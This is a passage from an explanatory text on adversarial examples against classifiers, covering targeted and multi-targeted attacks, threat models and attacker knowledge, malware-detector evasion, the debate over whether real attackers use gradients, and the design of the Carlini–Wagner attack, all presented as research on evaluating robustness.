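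The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. The paper's table labels the first and last columns "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", but according to the text, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases by sampling 100 target classes at random. Such a sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including the nearest of the 999 wrong classes. If the text is right, 0.32 is probably higher than the true untargeted minimum, and 2.22 may be too low for the hardest class.

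Carlini and Wagner also write that their L∞ attack can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages fit this claim only for the easiest target, where the average L∞ perturbation was 0.004, or one step on the 256-level scale. The average was 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) for a random target and 0.01 (about 2.5 steps) for the hardest.

Comparing attacks with different goals can reverse their ranking. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack DeepFool needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.91, nearly three times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed when it was also untargeted. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.96 for random targets, so DeepFool looks slightly better if its result is compared with that figure instead. Success rates can mislead in the same way. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on every ImageNet photograph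 in the easiest case, but on only 2% with a random target.

### What counts as a success

An untargeted success can mean very little when a dataset has many similar classes. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and some, such as the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, are hard for people to tell apart. Few people would call it a serious failure if an attack made a network mistake one of these terriers for the other. Networks also make such mistakes without an attacker. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose top five predictions included the correct class for 96% of images, but whose first choice was wrong often enough to distort the test. They therefore used only photographs that it had labelled correctly, because a mislabelled one needs no perturbation in the best case.

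Making a classifier label a terrier as an ostrich is better evidence that an attacker controls the output than making it label the terrier as another breed. A random target on ImageNet is usually unrelated to the object in the picture, so the average-case figure measures this kind of control better than the best-case figure does. But the untargeted minimum is still the right measure of how far an image can move before its label becomes unreliable, because a classifier that withstands every attempt to produce an ostrich may still confuse one breed of terrier with another after a tiny change.

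A real attacker's goal depends on what the system does with the label. Biggio and Roli's main examples come from security, where a malware author wants the detector to label a malicious program as legitimate. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes, they differ. Someone who wants to avoid being recognised by a camera may accept being identified as anyone else, while someone who wants to open another person's locked door must be identified as that person.

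Biggio and Roli also describe an experiment on the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which sorts objects into 28 classes. In one case they altered an image of a laundry detergent until the system labelled it a cup. This error would be dangerous in a robot that fetches drinks, whereas mistaking one detergent for another would probably do no harm. Counting the errors an untargeted attack causes doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

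### Why evaluators search one class at a time

Tests of a classifier usually count any error, which is what an untargeted attack aims to cause. Evaluators often run targeted attacks as well, because an untargeted search can get stuck pursuing one class when another would have produced an error.

In the three-class example, suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.4, which is enough to reach C but not B. The margin loss tracks the wrong class with the highest logit, which is B at the original image, so gradient steps increase δ₁ until the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget at (0.4, 0). There B is still 0.1 behind A, and no small move within the budget increases the margin loss, so the attack is stuck at a local maximum and fails. A search that increases Z_C − Z_A reaches (0, 0.4), where C leads A by 0.5.

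Starting from a random point within the budget helps only if C already scores higher than B there. Such points make up about a fifth of the budget's disc, so two random starts would succeed about 36% of the time, while two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always succeed. Cross-entropy happens to avoid the problem here. It weights each class's gradient by that class's probability, and C's steep slope outweighs B's higher probability, so the first steps lead mostly towards C.

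Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into the multi-targeted attack. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. An ordinary untargeted attack restarts PGD from several random points with the same loss. The multi-targeted attack instead raises Z_t − Z_y for a different wrong class t at each restart, and any misclassification counts as a success.

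Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and a convex set of allowed perturbations, running one search per wrong class always finds the best attack. Each search maximises a difference Z_t − Z_y, which is linear, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The margin loss is the maximum of these differences, so it can have several local maxima on the boundary of the allowed set.

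In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach, but 92.39% when only one was. Ordinary PGD thus does worst when there are few reachable errors, which is most likely with robust classifiers.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks because they aren't linear. Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks on adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples generated against them during training. Both attacks used the same number of gradient steps. The results below are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

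| Network and L∞ budget | Ordinary PGD | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, first network, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The multi-targeted attack was stronger on CIFAR-10 by only about half a percentage point, and slightly weaker on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the network being far from linear near the test images, which made extra random starts more helpful than a change of loss. In support of this, they found that the multi-targeted attack did better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

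The choice of search also affected a comparison between two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise. The network with these layers is more robust against random targets, and it also did better against ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach. An ordinary untargeted search would then be more likely to miss the remaining errors, even though they were no harder to produce.

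### The nine likeliest classes

Targeting every wrong class in turn is practical with ten classes but not with a thousand, so evaluators usually target only the wrong classes with the highest logits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that became a standard test. Two of the four are targeted, and each tries nine classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

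Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 forward and backward passes per image for AutoAttack, of which those two attacks use 4,527. At the same number of passes per target, covering all 999 wrong ImageNet classes would take about half a million passes per image.

The three-class example suggests that the nearest class might not be among the nine most likely, and Melamed and colleagues found images where this happens. In two of their ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed but an attack targeting the class ranked 18th or 52nd by logit succeeded. Their method, MALT, ranks the 100 most likely wrong classes by the linear rule, using the network's gradients at the image in place of the weights, and then runs a targeted attack on each of the top nine.

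On the five ImageNet networks tested, MALT found every error that AutoAttack found, plus a few more. The extra errors lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images out of 5,000. The MALT paper also tried ranking all the classes instead of the first 100 on one network, which made no difference. The larger benefit was speed. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image and ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet. For these networks, the nine most likely classes were nearly always an adequate shortlist of targets, although choosing targets better made most of AutoAttack's other computation unnecessary.

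Targeting the nine most likely wrong classes is still the practice in 2026. Scionis and colleagues include such runs in their pool of minimum-norm attacks and accept any misclassification the runs produce, but how much the runs help depends on the norm. An algorithm divided 12,000 forward and backward passes among the attacks according to how much each one improved the result. It gave targeted runs 5,200 passes under L0 and 4,700 under L2, but only 100 under L∞ and none under L1, where random restarts received most of the passes.

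## What a white-box attacker knows and may change

An attacker's goal may be one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Anyone testing a classifier must also make assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, which together make up a threat model.

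An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, how a real object such as an email becomes a list of numbers, the type of classifier, its trained weights, and its outputs for inputs the attacker submits. The attacker's capability covers which inputs they can alter, by how much, and whether some numbers in an input can only change together.

An attacker's knowledge of a classifier and ability to change its input vary independently. Someone who has downloaded a road-sign classifier may know every weight but be able to alter a sign only with stickers. Someone who uploads photographs to a website can change every pixel but may know nothing about the network that classifies them.

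The Lp budget and the box constraint describe the attacker's capability, and they are fairly generous because they allow changes to any pixel. Biggio and Roli narrow this by giving each pixel its own bounds. A pixel can't change if its lower and upper bounds both equal its current value, so fixing the background pixels this way restricts the attack to the object. Other kinds of data have other limits. For example, someone disguising malware has to keep it working, which may mean adding code but never removing any.

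The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now uses similar headings. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples count as integrity violations, because the system keeps running but gives wrong answers. The taxonomy has separate entries for evasion (attacks that alter inputs to a trained model) and black-box evasion.

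### What each piece of knowledge is for

White-box access gives an attacker several things, and each one serves a different step of the attack.

| What the attacker knows | What they use it for |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Turning a change at the network's input into a change to the file they submit |
| Architecture | Running the network and applying the chain rule back through its layers |
| Weights | Computing the logits, the loss and the gradient |
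| Defence | Including the defence in the objective and checking the attack against the whole system |

An attacker who has the architecture and weights can compute the gradients, provided every operation has a useful slope. Rounding doesn't have one, because its output stays constant and then jumps. An attacker who knows that a defence contains such a step can design the attack to account for it.

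Preprocessing can change the size of a perturbation. Suppose a system shrinks a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of four pixels. To raise one of the network's inputs by 0.01 with the least L2 change, the attacker has to raise all four pixels in the corresponding block by 0.01. The perturbation in the photograph then has the same L∞ size as the one at the network's input, but twice the L2 size.

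The table omits the training data because the basic attack doesn't use it. Once the weights are fixed, the gradient at an image depends only on the network and the image. Training data becomes useful when the attacker lacks the weights and has to train a substitute network.

### Attacking without the weights

Biggio and Roli call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker knows the kind of input features and usually the type of classifier, but not the weights or the training data. They also object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. Someone attacking a malware detector needs at least a rough idea of what it analyses, because inserting code that never runs will have no effect on a detector that only analyses how programs behave when they run.

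*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into three kinds. Score-based attacks use the target network's logits or probabilities, decision-based attacks use only its predicted labels, and transfer-based attacks use a different network, called a surrogate, to create an adversarial example in the hope that it also fools the target.

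The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with g = 4x₁ − 3x₂, shows how an attacker with less information needs more queries. An attacker who has the weights can read the gradient, (4, −3), from them without querying the model. An attacker who sees only scores needs three queries. The score is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.54 after raising x₁ by 0.01, and 0.47 after raising only x₂ by 0.01. Dividing each change in score by 0.01 gives 4 and −3. If the model returns probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio gives the same scores.

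An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from such small steps, because the label stays A, so they must first find the boundary. Lowering x₁ to 0 produces label B, and nine bisections then locate the crossing at 0.375 to within 0.001. Doing the same with x₂ finds a second crossing at 0.667. These two points determine the line, but finding them takes 21 queries, including one for the original image.

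A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which makes the differences much larger.

| Access | Cost of one gradient at this size |
|---|---|
| White-box | One forward and one backward pass |
| Scores only | 150,529 queries, changing one value at a time |
| Labels only | No direct estimate, since the attacker must find the boundary first |
| Surrogate only | One forward and one backward pass on the surrogate, and no queries to the victim |

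Ten gradient steps would take ten forward and ten backward passes with the weights, or about 1.5 million queries with scores alone. A score-based attacker can use far fewer queries by accepting a worse direction. If they measure the slope along m random directions in an n-dimensional input space, the best direction they can build from those measurements is typically √(m/n) times as steep as the true gradient. With about 1,500 queries per step instead of 150,000, the direction would be about one-tenth as steep.

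People who understand the system can manage with fewer queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their expertise. The contestants edited web pages rather than pixels, so the counts aren't directly comparable with those for images.

### Evading malware detectors in 2013

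Biggio and colleagues built their attack for detectors with two classes, malicious and legitimate. The detector computes a score g(x), known as a discriminant function, and flags the input when the score is zero or higher. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x and solves:

minimise g(x + δ), subject to: d(x + δ, x) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the distance between the two samples, and d_max is the largest distance allowed. This is a fixed-budget attack, unlike the minimum-norm attack of Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and colleagues chose it because a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop. In the two-pixel example, with class A as the malicious class, a perturbed input with g = −0.01 passes as legitimate, but it fails if the defender requires g to be below −0.05. An attacker who uses a full L∞ budget of 0.1 reaches g = −0.2 and still passes.

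The search uses projected gradient descent, the method behind the multi-targeted attack, to lower g instead of raising a loss. Every step covers the same distance, because the attacker first scales the gradient to length 1, and the search ends when the objective has almost stopped falling. (The stopping rule as printed subtracts the old and new values in the wrong order and would end the search after the first successful step.)

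Lowering g can lead the search to a place where the training data had no samples. Training does little to control the score there, so the descent may stop on a flat stretch that the detector still flags. A surrogate is even less reliable in such places because it may disagree with the real detector. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective:

minimise g(x + δ) − (λ/n) Σ k((x + δ − xᵢ)/h), subject to the same limit

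The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The kernel k shrinks as the altered sample gets farther from xᵢ, at a rate set by h. The sum thus estimates the density of legitimate samples around the altered sample, and λ multiplies this estimate. A larger λ pulls the search towards inputs that resemble legitimate ones, which Biggio and colleagues call mimicry. Mimicry usually requires more changes, because the search no longer takes the most direct route to a low score.

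The attack was tested at two levels of attacker knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained detector. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has to train a surrogate on other data from the same source. The attacker can label these data by querying the real detector and then run the same search on the surrogate.

The first demonstration used handwritten digits. The detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, trained on 100 images of 3s and 7s. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could change the grey levels of a 3 by a total of 5,000, an average of about 6 out of 255 for each of the 784 pixels. Without mimicry, the detector classified the altered 3 as a 7, although it looked little like one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the result looked like a mixture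 of the two digits. The direct search fooled the detector easily, so mimicry was unnecessary here.

In their main experiment, Biggio and colleagues split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files into halves for training and testing, and did this five times. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can rarely remove them without damaging it, so the counts could only rise. The budget was the number of added keywords, up to 50. The detectors' thresholds allowed false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files.

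With perfect knowledge and no mimicry, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past the linear SVM. The attack repeatedly added the keyword whose weight most helped evasion, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap of 100. This is the L1 solution from the two-pixel example, where the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which produces a curved boundary, was harder to evade.

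Attackers with limited knowledge did only slightly worse, although they trained their surrogates on 100 samples, a fifth as many as the real detectors were trained on. Biggio and colleagues labelled those samples by querying the real detector, but using the true labels gave similar results because the detector had classified almost all the samples correctly.

The small neural networks, with one hidden layer, seemed much more robust when the attack used descent on the score alone, because the search hardly moved for most malicious files. The networks passed their final score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g), where g is the sigmoid's output. That factor is 0.25 at the midpoint but about 0.000045 when the score before the sigmoid is 10. The objective then barely changes from one step to the next, and the search stops. Adding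 the density term for mimicry, with λ = 500, gave the search a direction and made evasion much more likely. The term also helped against one RBF detector, but it made attacks on the linear SVM less successful.

A white-box attacker could also have run gradient descent on the score before the final sigmoid. That score ranks the files in the same order, and using it avoids the flatness caused by the final sigmoid, though hidden sigmoid units can also cause flatness. The networks appeared robust at least partly because the search failed.

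### Who showed what first

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace research on them to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005, who showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. The attacker first changed the words with the largest weights, hiding those typical of spam or adding those typical of ordinary mail. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones without computing any weights.

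Nonlinear classifiers can be vulnerable to such attacks, although some researchers expected them to resist. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDFs against an RBF detector, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov also co-developed the gradient attack and later used it to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

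Biggio and Roli, who both worked on that paper, describe its findings and those of Szegedy and colleagues as parallel discoveries. Biggio's group wanted to evade security software, while Szegedy's was studying what deep networks had learned and didn't expect the changes to be almost invisible. Both papers appeared in 2013, which supports this account.

The earlier paper used a linear detector in its digit experiment and tested nonlinear ones on PDFs. Biggio and Roli therefore go too far when they write that it contained the first adversarial digits against nonlinear algorithms.

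Spam researchers were the first to deliberately evade linear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues developed a general gradient attack on nonlinear ones. Szegedy and colleagues showed that nearly invisible changes to an image could fool deep networks. Both 2013 papers reported that examples made to fool one model could also fool another. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF study, the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target, whereas Szegedy and colleagues also transferred examples between different types of model.

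### Why testers assume full access

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through theft, staff and reverse engineering, and they are slower and harder to replace than keys. By the same principle, a classifier's robustness shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

One could reply that the weights are the key. A good key is useless to anyone who guesses a similar one, but an attack made with one set of weights often works on another. Wang and colleagues measured this for more than a hundred attacks. In their main tests, they altered 1,000 photographs using only ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and then showed them to other networks. The L∞ budget was 16/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. These are some of the success rates:

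| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

ViT and Swin are transformers, which have a very different architecture from ResNet-50. Ten ordinary steps doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on the other networks, because the perturbation was fitted too closely to the surrogate. OPS, the strongest attack in these tests, averages over many random changes to the image and the surrogate. It fooled ViT on nine in ten photographs without access to that model.

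The adversarially trained network was more robust. Its error rate was close to 40% under nearly every weak attack, so it may have made many of the same errors on the unaltered photographs.

The benchmark also favours the attacker in other ways. Its perturbation budget is twice the 8/255 common in robustness tests, and the surrogate and its victims use the same ImageNet classes. A company's private classifier may use unusual classes and data that outsiders can't collect. In the 2013 experiments on digits, transfer was weak between networks that shared no training images until the researchers enlarged the perturbations. A surrogate can often replace access to the victim, but we can't assume it always will.

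An attacker often doesn't need a surrogate, because anyone can download ResNet-50 and many other trained networks. NIST notes that organisations increasingly use pre-trained models directly or adapt them to a new task. If a product uses a published network unchanged, everyone has white-box access to it. If a company retrains only the last layer, an attacker still knows all the others. Developers also publish the weights of many large language models, so full access is a realistic assumption for them too.

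Another reason to assume full access is that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label, an attacker with less knowledge can't find one either. The true worst case therefore covers every attacker who can make the same changes.

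A white-box test may miss errors if its search is weak, so its result is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, not the empirical upper bound that Biggio and Roli describe. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a classifier appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, and treat it as a sign that the test is incomplete.

Full access is also convenient for developers testing their own models, because they already have the weights. Hiding the weights from the tester would only make the search for adversarial examples slower and less thorough.

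### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

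They also examined data from a commercial phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. Those in a small sample of the rest used tricks that attackers have known for decades.

Neither search could rule out gradient attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database won't include evasions that nobody noticed. The phishing sample contained pages near the detector's boundary, but the attack of Biggio and colleagues is designed to move inputs well past the boundary, where the detector's confidence is high and wouldn't prompt a human check.

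Their argument about the money and effort an attack takes is harder to dismiss. Attackers choose the cheapest and easiest method that works, and a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that send many queries, and the final decision isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, but only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

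*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of network intrusion detectors. It argues that real intruders have no access to a detector's gradients and cannot query it, and that the features constrain one another too tightly to be changed arbitrarily. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that the conditions assumed by all six types of attack it studied, including evasion, do occur in practice. But companies usually either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or give them no access at all, and research on black-box attacks tends to assume more queries than companies would allow. Some attacks need few queries,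 so Grosse and colleagues don't conclude that such systems are safe. The participants came from personal contacts, social media and online groups, so they may not represent the industry.

An attacker can find the same weaknesses without gradients, because the model's errors exist regardless of how the attacker searches for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using the gradient to choose them. This attacker has to try more candidates, because they have no gradient to show which bytes matter.

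According to NIST, researchers and others have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, and the impact of these attacks is growing. Its vision examples include stop signs that a classifier mistakes for speed limit signs and glasses that cause a system to misidentify the wearer. The best-known cases of both kinds were research experiments, so they show that such attacks are possible but are not evidence that criminals use them.

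### Do small perturbations describe a real threat?

A different objection concerns capability. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. They sorted attackers by what they actually have to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The particular content | Streaming a boxing match illegally past a copyright filter |
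| An innocent appearance | Disguising a face under the eyes of security guards |
| A function or message | Malware that still runs, or spam that still advertises |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone in private |

Viewers of an illegally streamed boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a wide border. A malware author can rewrite the whole program. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning.

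An Lp limit also rules out some changes that people hardly notice. If a page of black text on white moves one pixel to the left, pixels along the edges of the letters switch between 0 and 1. The L∞ size of that change is 1, the largest possible, though few readers would see a difference.

These examples weaken the case for a small Lp budget as a description of attackers, but an attack found within that budget also works under any looser rules that permit the same small changes. If a faint perturbation fools a copyright filter, a pirate who may also crop the video can use that perturbation too. However, a filter that resists every faint perturbation may still fail when someone crops the video.

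Biggio and Roli separate two uses of adversarial examples that researchers often confuse. Finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error measures how sensitive a classifier is. For a security test, they prefer an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, and they recommend repeating the test with increasing budgets. Plotting accuracy against budget can reverse a choice between two classifiers, because the one that makes fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

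*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that it is still unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. A white-box score can overstate the danger if attackers can't reach the model, query it freely or control individual pixels, and understate it if they can use cruder methods than the test allows. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that making a stop-sign classifier resist tiny perturbations would improve it if it then misread ordinary signs more often, since a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

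## The Carlini–Wagner attack

By 2016, existing white-box attacks almost always failed on networks trained with defensive distillation. It was unclear whether this defence had eliminated adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. To find out, Carlini and Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, built three stronger attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms.

Their L2 attack keeps the outline of the L-BFGS method but changes the penalty, the handling of the box constraint and the solver. The problem becomes:

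minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), subject to: x + δ stays in [0,1]ⁿ

The constant c now multiplies the misclassification penalty f instead of the perturbation's size, so the attacker looks for the smallest c that works.

### A penalty that stops at the boundary

Carlini and Wagner wanted a penalty that is zero or negative when the label is t and positive otherwise. They settled on the logit margin:

f(x + δ) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ )

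With κ set to 0, the penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class outscores the target class, and it is zero when the target scores highest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the advantage over cross-entropy, because once the label has changed, the solver only has to reduce the distance.

This fixes one of the L-BFGS method's faults. In the earlier example with three options, no value of the constant made the smaller of the two successful perturbations optimal, because the larger one's extra confidence lowered its cross-entropy. The logit margin is zero for both, so the smaller one has the lower objective at any c. If c is large enough, its objective is also lower than that of leaving the image unchanged.

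Carlini and Wagner state that there is always a value of c for which the penalised problem and the original one have the same optimal solution. This is true for the logit margin as long as the margin doesn't level off just before the boundary. However, a gradient-based solver may not find that solution.

### Why some penalties have no good constant

A two-class example shows how the penalty affects the choice of c. Suppose the other class leads the target by 10 logits at the original image. Moving a distance s in the best direction reduces the lead to 10 − 10s, so the smallest successful perturbation has size 1. Let p be the target's softmax probability, which is 0.00005 at the original image and 0.5 at the boundary.

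The solver compares the slope of the penalty, multiplied by c, with the slope of the squared size, which is 2s.

| Penalty | Slope at the original image | Slope on reaching the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target, −ln p | −10 | −5 |
| Softmax probability, max(0.5 − p, 0) | −0.00045 | −2.5 |
| Logit margin, max(10 − 10s, 0) | −10 | −10 |

A gradient search that starts at the original image and takes very small steps stops at these distances:

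| c (multiplies the penalty) | Cross-entropy | Softmax probability | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 (fails) | below 0.001 (fails) | 0.50 (fails) |
| 1 | 1.12 | below 0.001 (fails) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.002 (fails) | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The softmax probability is almost flat near the original image, so the search gets stuck there unless the constant c is above about 162. At the boundary, a c of 0.8 would be enough to balance the distance term. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about 200 times too large at the boundary, and a solver taking ordinary steps would jump towards the target with the distance term having almost no effect.

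The effect is much larger in real networks. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ with the softmax probability, the attack needed an average constant of a million.

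They say that the same argument explains the poor results of cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit cross-entropy for the target class. The slope of that loss with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. This is close to −1 at the start, so the search can make progress immediately. Cross-entropy does poorly in the table because the loss keeps falling as p rises, even after the label has changed. The final distance therefore depends on c, and only c = 0.4 gives the right answer.

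The logit margin gives the right answer for every c from 0.2 upwards in this example, but only because the steps are tiny and the path is straight. With a deep network, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest, even if it leads to a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that succeeded gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

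### Asking for a confident mistake

The parameter κ, called the confidence, sets how many logits the target must lead by before the penalty stops falling. At κ = 0, a tie is enough. Raising κ to 5 requires a lead of 5 logits, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. In the example above, this change moves the stopping point from 1 to 1.5.

An attacker might accept the larger perturbation because it is more likely to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had found that enlarging perturbations made them transfer better, and raising κ makes the search itself produce larger ones. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

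Values of κ are not comparable across networks. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but a lead of 5 logits then requires only the perturbation that a lead of 0.5 required before.

### Keeping pixels in range

L-BFGS-B can handle bounds on each pixel, but most solvers used to train networks can't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the bounds with such solvers.

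Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit, so a pixel that reaches 1.1 is reset to 1. This can interfere with solvers that use momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next, because their stored history no longer matches the adjusted image.

Clipping lets the solver's variable leave the valid pixel range and limits only the value used to compute the penalty. If the variable rises to 1.2, the network receives 1. A small change to the variable then has no effect on the penalty, so the penalty's gradient is zero and gives the solver no information that lowering the pixel would help.

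The third method replaces each pixel with a new variable w that has no limits:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. The solver can therefore use any value of w.

This substitution is also nearly flat close to 0 and 1. A pixel with value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 at a value of 0.99. For a pixel of exactly 0 or 1, w would have to be infinite, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scale slightly. These effects matter most on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white.

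### Seven penalties and three box methods

Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of seven penalties and these three methods on 1,000 random instances. They report only the MNIST results because the penalties ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table below gives the average L2 size of the perturbation for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate where it was below 100%. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

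| Penalty | tanh | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| f₂: margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃: f₂ with softplus | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄: target's probability, up to 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅: logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| f₆: logit margin | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
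| f₇: f₆ with softplus | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

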